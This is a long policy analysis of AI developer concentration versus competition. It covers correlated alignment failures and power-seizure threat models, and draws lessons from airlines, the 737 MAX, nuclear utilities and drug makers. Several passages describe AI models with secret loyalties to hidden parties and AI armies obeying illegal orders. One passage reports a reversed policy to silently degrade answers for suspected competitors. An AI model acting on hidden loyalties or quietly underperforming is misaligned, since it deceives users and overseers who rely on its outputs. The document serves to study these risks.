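Having several developers would protect against a wrong idea about alignment if each tried a different idea, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Spiro suggests three possible causes of the models' shared mistakes, which are also reasons to expect shared safety problems. Developers train on much of the same internet text, use the same basic design, and adjust their models with similar human feedback. Distillation may be a fourth cause, because a model trained on another's answers can learn its mistakes too.

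*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different alignment techniques would fail for the same reasons. This matters within a company as well as between companies, because several layers of protection are little better than one if they all fail for the same reason. The paper recommends more research on techniques that fail differently from the leading ones. Its analysis is theoretical and covers only some techniques, so it does not measure how much today's developers differ.

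The number of companies doesn't determine the number of approaches, since one company could try several and five could all use the same one. But a company has commercial reasons to concentrate on whichever method makes its current products work best. Managers who disagree with that choice can start a rival only if the market has room for one. Forethought points out that competition also gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in a joint evaluation in 2025.

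An outside check works better if the checker makes different mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade another, the grader tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The problem was worse for models from the grader's own company. A rival company's model is therefore a somewhat better checker, but the small differences between companies in the same study suggest that it is still far from independent.

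Using different alignment methods would help most before any model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If one method fails visibly in a weak model, developers can drop it and copy one that worked. Once a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage, the least reliable method in use determines the overall risk. A regulator could want many alignment methods tested in the laboratory and still allow only the best-tested ones in the most capable models.

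## How much power would a few developers hold?

A model that works perfectly and never leaves its owner's computers can still be dangerous if the owner uses it to take power. Opponents of concentration often have this danger in mind, but they use "power" to mean several different things.

### Market, political and coercive power

A developer has market power if it can raise prices or turn customers away without losing much business. It has political power if it can shape the rules that apply to it. It has coercive power if it can seize or keep control of a country against other people's will.

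Frontier developers already have some market power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of 88% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of the language-model use that businesses built into their own software. The three still have to compete with each other on price. Personal agents could weaken that competition, because Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Von Thun warns that whoever controls the agents could charge sellers unreasonable commissions.

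Market power can become political power when profits pay for lobbying, or when officials can't do their jobs without a company's product. That can become coercive power if the police and the army also depend on the product, and the law leaves the company in control of it. The company's managers could then threaten to switch the systems off, or turn them against the government. But customers may leave, voters may object, and officials may keep a second supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will happen. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

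A company has gained the power of a state before. The East India Company began as a trading monopoly and conquered much of India with its own army. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers mutinied, and the British government took over its territories the following year. A company with an army of AI systems might not face such a mutiny.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove the usual obstacles to a takeover. The plotters could be the heads of an AI company, a head of state or military commanders. The report describes three dangers, and having rival developers would protect against some of them much more than others.

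One danger is that obedient AI systems could let a few people stage a coup. A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each has a 1% chance of exposing it, and one exposure is enough to stop it. The plot then has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%.

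Having more developers can make it easier for a ruler to buy an AI army that obeys illegal orders. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to sell one, a ruler who can ask five developers has a 41% chance of finding a willing seller. Rival developers help more after the sale, because if an army uses systems from three developers, a plotter who controls one of them may face resistance from the other two. A rival could also supply courts and legislatures with equally capable systems to detect and resist the plot.

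Another danger is a secret loyalty, where a model secretly serves someone else while appearing to serve its users. Davidson and his co-authors worry that such a model could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that current models cannot carry out sophisticated schemes of this kind but may soon be able to. They consider all the main defences underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get better ones funded.

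Rival developers can help detect secret loyalties in AI models, because they employ people who know how to examine a model and who gain from exposing a competitor. Forethought expects these loyalties to be harder to detect when fewer independent organisations have that expertise. A rival could test a competitor's public model for suspicious behaviour, but it would not normally see the training records or any unreleased model. Outside auditors with access to both could probably find more.

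The third danger is exclusive access, where a small group has far better AI than everyone else and uses it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. The number of close rivals matters most here. A company can keep its best models to itself if it has no close competitors, but otherwise it has to sell them to keep its customers. A rival with a similar model could also use it to find and fix the weaknesses that the group wants to exploit.

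But a short lead may be enough. If AI made research ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old speed. Forethought suggests limiting the gap by making the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. That would help only if the other developers could protect those weights from theft.

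All three dangers depend on AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level. She expected AI to eventually automate most or all human work, and her argument is much weaker for someone who doesn't expect that.

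### If labour loses its value

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes, so rulers and employers have practical reasons to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work, their owners would need everyone else less.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI capital loses its incentive to look after its citizens, much as some oil states did when they no longer relied on taxing people's work. It therefore recommends that governments tax AI use before that incentive disappears. But its history is shaky. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

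Norway also has a lot of oil, but it remains a democracy and invests the profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses Norway as a counterexample and makes the broader objection that wages can rise even when workers get a smaller share of income. For example, if output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, the average wage rises from 60 to 80. The paper estimates that labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it studied.

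This is a good answer to the fear that automation must make workers poorer, but it does less to address the fear that they will lose power. A well-paid worker has little leverage if an employer can replace them with an AI system the next day. The wage result also assumes a competitive economy, so it is least reassuring if a few developers have a lot of market power. The paper concedes that democratic governments could become less stable if workers do not own much of the capital.

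*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Qureshi similarly asked Hadshar why anyone would give up political rights that took decades to win. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagines parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and those candidates competing to offer the best handouts. In this scenario, voters get richer and let a small group decide foreign policy and investment.

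Hadshar's story shows how elections could survive but control little, though several things would have to go wrong together. She also notes that voters could use AI to organise. It is also unclear how soon labour might lose its value, since *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely.

Adding developers would do little to restore workers' leverage. If AI companies could run the economy without workers, ten companies would need them no more than one would. Competition could still make AI services cheaper, which would help people use AI for their own purposes. But whether people had income from sources other than work would depend mainly on who owned the companies and how governments taxed them.

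### How well do rivals check each other?

Rivals have helped to end some regimes that held very concentrated power. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union had visible competitors that organised their societies differently and eventually did better. A regime with no rivals might last much longer.

Competing developers are a less reliable check because they share some interests. All of them might gain from weak liability rules, and some own stakes in others. The five American frontier developers are also all subject to American law, so a president who could command one could probably command all five. Having five developers is therefore better protection against an ambitious company head than against an ambitious president.

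Five companies still offer some protection against a president. Forethought argues that a government has only one president and limited attention, so it would become more closely tied to each company if there were fewer of them. Five companies also have five boards and five sets of employees who might object, and overcoming all of them would take a government time and attract attention.

Spreading capability more widely brings a different danger, because more people could misuse it. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, giving it to a thousand organisations may limit its developer's power, but something could go wrong at any of them. This tradeoff is much better for abilities that help people detect fraud or repair software than for abilities that mainly help attackers.

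Rules inside a company could limit power even when there are few rivals. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic prohibits its models from helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. If the model follows it reliably, such a rule could stop a customer or even a rogue manager, but not executives who can retrain the model. An outside audit is harder for executives to evade, but Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the results of the audits in the White House accord.

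Public control has a cost too. Hadshar notes that government oversight could prevent a coup by a company but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Even audits for secret loyalties could weaken a check on government, because a well-meaning company might have hidden a way to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them. (That would be a strange safeguard to rely on, since voters would have no way of knowing whether the company meant well.)

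Dividing control within the state could reduce this problem. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems. A court or legislature that could inspect a model and order changes would make it harder for either a company or a president to act alone. A country with three developers and that arrangement might be better protected than one with ten developers that all answered to the president.

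### Who should decide who gets access?

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), thinks a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the best models and which research they can do. He objects to this "permissioned frontier", as he calls it, though he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons.

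Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make some of a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it. Anthropic had a reason to worry about copying, but refusing openly would have told honest researchers that their results might be wrong.

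Konwinski also argues that concentration makes AI less safe, because "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation improved as talented people challenged assumptions and found mistakes, so more researchers should be able to study the most capable models. He compares this with the internet, whose open protocols let people build on it without a company's permission. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and enough computing power to work at the frontier.

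The argument is strongest for research that finds flaws in models, and weaker for access to everything a model can do. Engineers can investigate a crashed aircraft and fix the next one, but that kind of correction fails if the first mistake is irreversible. Web protocols also never gave their users the skills to make a pathogen. Konwinski does not want unconditional openness, so somebody would still have to decide who could use the commons and for what. He also concedes that the commons would have a smaller budget than the largest companies, so it could expose their mistakes more easily than it could rival their power.

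Forethought's best guess is that merging all Western AI development would do more harm than good, but it describes what could make central control the better choice. Governments might be unable to secure several developers or stop them from racing. A central body might have reliable checks on its power. Or the risk of losing control of AI, or of many people getting catastrophic weapons, might outweigh the risk of dictatorship.

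Suppose, with invented numbers, that central control would lower the chance of an uncontrolled AI or a catastrophic weapon from 20% to 12%, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 7%. If the outcomes are equally bad, central control is better by three percentage points. If it lowered the first risk only from 5% to 3%, it would be worse by three points. This helps explain why careful people disagree. Forethought's researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and they doubt that a central project would keep to its checks once it had enormous power.

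A government can control development without running it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested giving the US government authority to block training or releases, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. These measures would leave several companies in place. A government that can only block development is also less dangerous than one that can direct the models, although it could still use its veto to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder if the government had to publish its reasons and the company could quickly appeal to a court.

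### Signs that power is concentrating

An early sign of concentrated power would be a growing gap between the models developers use themselves and those that others can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported concerns from more than two dozen sources. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

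Withholding a dangerous model may well be right, but it gives the developer exclusive access. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders would have more reason to worry if the gap between internal and released models kept growing at only one company, or if the company used a withheld model to trade, lobby or speed up its own research. Developers could reveal much of this by regularly reporting to an outside body what their best internal models can do and who uses them.

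Restricted releases are harder to interpret. Business Today reports that one option being considered is offering the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A developer that publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal is probably restricting access to manage a danger, but one that admits its commercial partners while turning away equally careful critics and competitors is using its market power.

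Governments also need to know how much they depend on each supplier. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey finding that about 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI companies for strategic and security capabilities. Frequent use doesn't by itself show dependence, and a government can buy from several developers, as the Pentagon did in 2025. But several contracts offer little protection if each agency has built its work around a different supplier and cannot switch. A government could test its dependence on a supplier by going without that supplier's AI for a day and seeing which agencies can still do their work.

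## What do airlines, aircraft makers and nuclear utilities show?

We can't yet tell from frontier AI's short record whether a few developers are safer than many, but other dangerous industries have longer records. The United States began letting airlines compete freely on price in 1978. Boeing raced a single rival to sell the 737 MAX. American utilities sold almost half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that compete in wholesale markets, while Japan left its reactors mostly to regional monopolies.

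### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 a federal board controlled the fares and routes of American airlines. Economists argued that airlines competed on service because they could not compete on price, as the economist Nancy Rose explains. So people feared that price competition would erode qualities passengers cannot easily see, such as safety. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes critics who were sure this had happened. But the 1978 law deregulated only fares and routes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety.

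The accident record did not support the critics. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose found no increase in risk after 1978, using a statistical model that let the average accident rate change freely from year to year. From 1980 to 1986 these airlines had about three accidents per million departures, counting any that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

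This evidence is weaker than it seems. The data contain only about 33 accidents a year, so chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 17%. Safety was also improving for other reasons, and the accident rate fell by about 7% a year in a version of the model with a steady trend. Better aircraft could have hidden a small increase in danger caused by competition.

Rose focused mainly on profits, comparing each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin keeps the cost of an accident out of the profits that might explain it. Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual level, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose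 compares each airline only with its own record in other years. The explanation therefore can't just be that good managers run airlines that are both profitable and safe.

The link looks strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose estimates that a five-percentage-point fall in the margin would raise a small airline's accident rate by 11% to 15%, but finds no clear effect for large airlines. In the accident data, this difference could be due to chance. It is much clearer in reports of less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, though some airlines may report such incidents more fully than others.

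A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The riskiest airline would then be one that is close to its target and can reach it by spending a little less on safety. Both studies may be partly right, since an airline in obvious trouble may also attract more inspectors.

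Neither result depends on how many rivals an airline has, since a monopolist can lose money in a recession and a company with many rivals can earn good profits while demand is growing. Rose's method also removes anything that affects every airline equally in a given year, such as an industry-wide squeeze on profits after deregulation, so it measures the effect of doing worse than other airlines. To draw a conclusion about the number of rivals, we would also need to know how much an extra rival cuts profits. If an extra rival cut margins by two percentage points (an invented figure), Rose's main estimate would imply only about 2% more accidents.

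Rose suggests that the FAA could use her findings to decide where to send inspectors. An AI regulator could likewise monitor a developer more closely when it is running short of money, however many competitors it has.

Deregulation also let in new airlines, whose safety is harder to judge. Barnett and Higgins (1989) found a higher risk of death per flight on the new jet airlines than on established ones, but Kanafani and Keeler (1989) found no significant difference. Small airlines make too few flights for their accident records to show quickly how safe they are. An airline that averages three accidents per million departures and makes 100,000 flights a year has a 74% chance of a year without an accident, and one of the same size with twice that accident rate has a 55% chance.

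Passengers probably did little to keep airlines safe. Savage observes in a chapter on airline safety that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that market failures leave little difference between mainstream airlines. The good safety record after 1978 is better evidence for safety regulation and improving technology than for pressure from competitors.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with new engines expected to burn up to 15% less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what Boeing did next. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's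 *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

At first Boeing did not plan to copy Airbus. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring, the head of American Airlines reportedly warned Boeing that his company, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, and had commitments for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

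The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could cause a stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when the aircraft was not close to stalling.

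Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators. In 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the rules did not require it to.

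The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a company survey that month, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they felt "undue pressure". In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

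The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

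This history shows that two companies are enough for a dangerous race. Boeing changed its plans because one rival had a better product and one large customer was about to leave. This fits the earlier calculation for Gan's type of contest, in which the second firm adds more pressure to hurry than all later firms combined.

The 737 MAX also shows customers rewarding lower costs without being able to judge safety. When airlines ordered the aircraft, they could see its fuel consumption and training costs, but not how MCAS would behave when a sensor failed. Even after the first crash, investors did not expect Boeing to lose much business. Its shares rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 nine days before the second. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than the $7 billion it may have saved by not designing a new aircraft.

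The case cannot show whether more rivals or fewer would have prevented the crashes. Boeing's original plan suggests that a monopolist would have taken longer and designed a new aircraft, but new aircraft have flaws too. The FAA grounded Boeing's 787, a new design, in 2013 after battery fires. Airbus was in the same race and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster in those years. People study the 737 MAX because it crashed, so the case is weak evidence of how often such races end badly.

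Opponents of concentration can use the same case. Boeing merged with its last American rival in large airliners, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Current and former employees told the House committee that financial targets gradually took priority over engineering after the merger. The committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. With only one American manufacturer left, the FAA could not compare Boeing's answers with those of another company under the same delegation system.

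### Nuclear plants that changed owners

American nuclear plants offer a cleaner test because only some of them changed owners. Until the late 1990s, most belonged to utilities that sold electricity at regulated prices. Then many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2011) recounts that some policymakers feared profit-seeking owners would ignore safety, while others expected the new owners to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

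To illustrate the second argument, suppose electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day. An independent owner loses that revenue for each day a fault keeps the reactor shut. A regulated utility could often still recover much of its cost from its customers.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the operating performance of US nuclear reactors rose 10% with deregulation and consolidation, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. Their data follow individual reactors over 40 years (NBER, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, 2011). But reactors that produce more electricity aren't necessarily safer, since an owner could shorten an outage by skipping maintenance.

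In the 2014 version of her paper, Hausman therefore examined safety directly, comparing changes in several safety measures at plants that were sold and plants that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes improvements that all plants shared. In an invented example, if yearly safety incidents fell from 10 to 6 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer incidents a year, not four. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, while the plants generated more electricity.

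This is the best evidence here that market pressure can improve safety, but no American reactor melted down in the period, so any such study has to rely on warning signs and smaller failures. The comparison also assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If buyers chose plants with unusual room for improvement, some of the gain might have come anyway.

The sales also gave plants new owners, ended their regulated prices and often moved them into larger fleets, so neither study can show that consolidation alone caused the improvement. A company with ten reactors can use what it learns at one to fix the others, but it might have done so under regulated prices too. The industry also didn't become very concentrated. The three largest owners had a third of the capacity, which adds only about 370 points to the HHI if they were equal in size, so the sales provide little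 evidence about the effects of going from three companies to one.

The same incentive can work against safety, because an owner loses money when it stops a reactor to look for a fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Months earlier the owner had persuaded the regulator to let it delay a shutdown for inspection. Hausman (2014) also warned that the fleet was ageing and that some plants might struggle to stay profitable. If nuclear plants are like Rose's smaller airlines, safety could suffer when their profits shrink.

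### Hostages of each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear companies agreed to police one another, and by the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do it. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so that each company's future depended on the worst operator.

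INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. It grades what they find and keeps the results from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A low grade can also cost money, because the mutual company that insures the plants' property requires INPO membership and considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute.

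The system has had some effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board criticising its management, and the top executives left.

Rees's book is a detailed case study and doesn't compare nuclear power with an industry that had no body like INPO. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after INPO began its work, but the NRC had also become stricter, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. Rees thought INPO depended on the NRC, which could step in if a company ignored its peers. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation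 among the themes of reviews after nuclear accidents.

### Japan's regional monopolies

In Japan, ten regional monopolies supplied electricity to nearly all households, and nine of them ran nuclear plants. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

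An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that the plant could lose all power if a tsunami rose above the level of the site, but TEPCO did not prepare for one and the regulator did not force it to. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission also found that the industry had used its greater expertise and its political influence to weaken or delay new rules.

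TEPCO had no rival for its household customers and could charge prices that covered its costs, so it had the time and money to protect the plant. Neither a race nor a price war can explain this failure. The race models would not predict this danger, because in them a developer without rivals has every reason to take care.

Monopoly does not fully explain the failure either. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another regional monopoly, was closer to the earthquake's centre but stood on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. A regulator that wanted to compare operators could have asked TEPCO why its plant was lower. Most American nuclear utilities were also regional monopolies until the late 1990s, but the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. (American plants did not face a comparable tsunami, so this is not a fair contest between the two systems.)

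### When competition or concentration was safe

Competition among airlines did little visible harm when a regulator could ground them and investigators published the causes of crashes. The 737 MAX was more dangerous because the FAA had left much of the checking to the manufacturer and did not know what it was missing. AI is closer to the 737 MAX case, since the public learned of Gemini's break-ins months late and no public agency receives the results of the White House accord's audits.

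INPO shows that companies can hold each other to a standard even when there are many of them. It began with dozens of members, but a common regulator and shared liability gave them strong reasons to cooperate. They also lost little by opening their plants to each other, because all reactors produce the same electricity and, before deregulation, a utility could not take a neighbour's customers by copying its methods. AI companies could lose more, since an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model could learn how to compete with it.

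AI developers could still copy the visits, grades and insurance links, but they would need inspectors who do not work for a rival. They would also need a reason to care about each other's failures. A rule that paused every developer's riskiest work after a serious accident at one of them would give them one, but it would also punish careful developers. The NRC, by contrast, could penalize the company at fault by closing its plant.

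## What do medicines, hospitals, banks and inspection firms show?

Hospitals that buy generic drugs, much like the airlines that ordered the 737 MAX, know what a product costs but not how carefully its maker worked. Failures in medicine, banking and inspection are common enough for researchers to count them and compare markets with more and less competition.

### Drug makers that compete on price

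A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. All copies have the same active ingredient, and their makers must meet minimum manufacturing standards set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some factories do much better than the minimum, for example by using statistics to catch problems early or by arranging backup production. But hospitals seldom know which factory made a drug or how good that factory is. According to the FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), a report by a federal task force, buyers therefore tend to choose between generics "based solely on price". A maker that spends more on reliability cannot charge more for it.

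FDA economists examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems caused 62% of the shortages, unexpected demand 12%, and natural disasters 5%. The drugs were mostly old and cheap, with a median price of $8.73 per pill or injection. Some contracts let a group of hospitals drop a supplier as soon as a rival offered a lower price, and penalties for failing to deliver were generally weak. The link from low prices to poor quality is the least supported part of this account, because the data show which factories had quality problems but not whether thin profits caused them.

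In a working paper, the economist Ali Yurukoglu studied injectable drugs before and after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, reduced its payments for them. He found that shortages were less likely when profit margins were higher, much as Rose's airlines had fewer accidents after profitable years. But higher margins may have reduced shortages by attracting more manufacturers rather than by paying for better maintenance.

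In 2013, Woodcock and Wosińska, who both worked at the FDA, argued that economic incentives were driving these shortages. In 2011, 251 drugs went into shortage, and 73% of them were sterile injectables. They suggested giving buyers simple measures of manufacturing quality, like restaurant hygiene grades, according to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Dr. Wosińska*, Wosińska (2025) told the US Senate that information alone would not be enough, because most hospitals do not bear the cost when supplies fail. Early warnings can make a shortage worse, since the hospitals that hear first buy up the remaining stock. She still wants the FDA to publish quality ratings, but together with payments that reward reliable supply.

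Generic drugs also show that the number of firms can be a poor measure of competition. The FDA cites research in which 40% of generic drug markets had only one manufacturer and the median market had two. Yet prices stayed low, partly because many other companies could enter. Companies were selling only 39% of the generic products they had approval to sell. Such a market can have the disadvantages of both competition and concentration, with too little profit to pay for reliability and too few factories to replace one that fails.

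*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) tested whether competition affects quality, using the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition each company faced. The study covered 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018). Companies with more competition had more recalls for serious defects, which can injure or kill patients, but fewer for minor ones such as small labelling mistakes.

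Managers have little choice about a serious recall but can often avoid a minor one. The most likely explanation is that competition made manufacturing worse and also made companies less willing to admit small mistakes. This is only an association, and companies with many competitors may differ in other ways, such as by making older drugs. But it is a reason for an AI regulator to be careful with reported incidents, because a developer that reports few may just not be disclosing them all.

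### The flooded Baxter factory

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the US supply of intravenous (IV) fluids. Hospitals use these fluids for everything from routine hydration to treating sepsis. About two weeks later, another hurricane approached a Florida factory that made a further 25% (Mundell, 2024, *U.S. Scrambles to Find Hospital IV Fluids After Helene Damages NC Plant*). Measured by factory, the HHI for IV fluids was at least 4,225 (60² + 25²).

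Baxter's rivals could not make up the loss. Drug factories typically run at more than 80% of capacity, according to the FDA's 2019 report. If that was true of the factories that made the other 40% of IV fluids, running them at full capacity would have added at most 10% of national supply, a sixth of what Baxter had been making in North Carolina.

*The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts in hospital logistics. Nine of the 17 who replied worked at hospitals with backup suppliers, but none of those hospitals got enough fluid to end its shortage. Five of the 17 hospitals cancelled planned operations. Only 17 of the 200 people contacted replied, so these figures may not be typical. Hospitals had already had a warning in 2017, when a hurricane damaged three Baxter IV-fluid factories in Puerto Rico and caused a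 national shortage.

Patients may have suffered less than this suggests. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 15,847 admissions to one Utah hospital before and after it began to save fluid. Average use fell from 5.5 bags per patient to 3.5. The odds of acute kidney injury rose by about 10%, but deaths did not change significantly. The hospital mainly cut routine use, some of which patients probably hadn't needed. However, this was a large teaching hospital, and smaller ones may have coped less well.

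Production at the factory returned to normal in less than five months, according to Baxter's *Hurricane Helene Summary* (2025). But the FDA did not declare an end to the shortage of saline, the most common IV fluid, until 8 August 2025, the American Hospital Association reported in *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage* (2025). Saline had already been scarce before the storm.

The hurricane caused the emergency, though low profits from price competition do discourage companies from paying for spare capacity. Supply in the emergency depended on the number of factories and how much more they could make. A monopolist with six factories in different states would have been safer than six companies that all bought from one factory.

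### Hospitals with fixed and negotiated prices

Competition among hospitals has a better record, at least where they cannot choose their prices. Ball and colleagues note that competition improves quality when a regulator sets prices, but that studies disagree about its effect when companies set their own.

A formula that Dorfman and Steiner published in 1954, which the economist Martin Gaynor applied to hospitals in a 2006 review, explains the difference. If a hospital chooses both its price and its quality, then to maximise profit it spends this share of its price on quality:

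**share spent on quality = quality elasticity ÷ price elasticity**

The quality elasticity is the percentage of extra patients a hospital gains by spending 1% more on quality. The price elasticity is the percentage it loses by charging 1% more. A new rival makes patients more sensitive to both. If price sensitivity rises more than quality sensitivity, the share falls.

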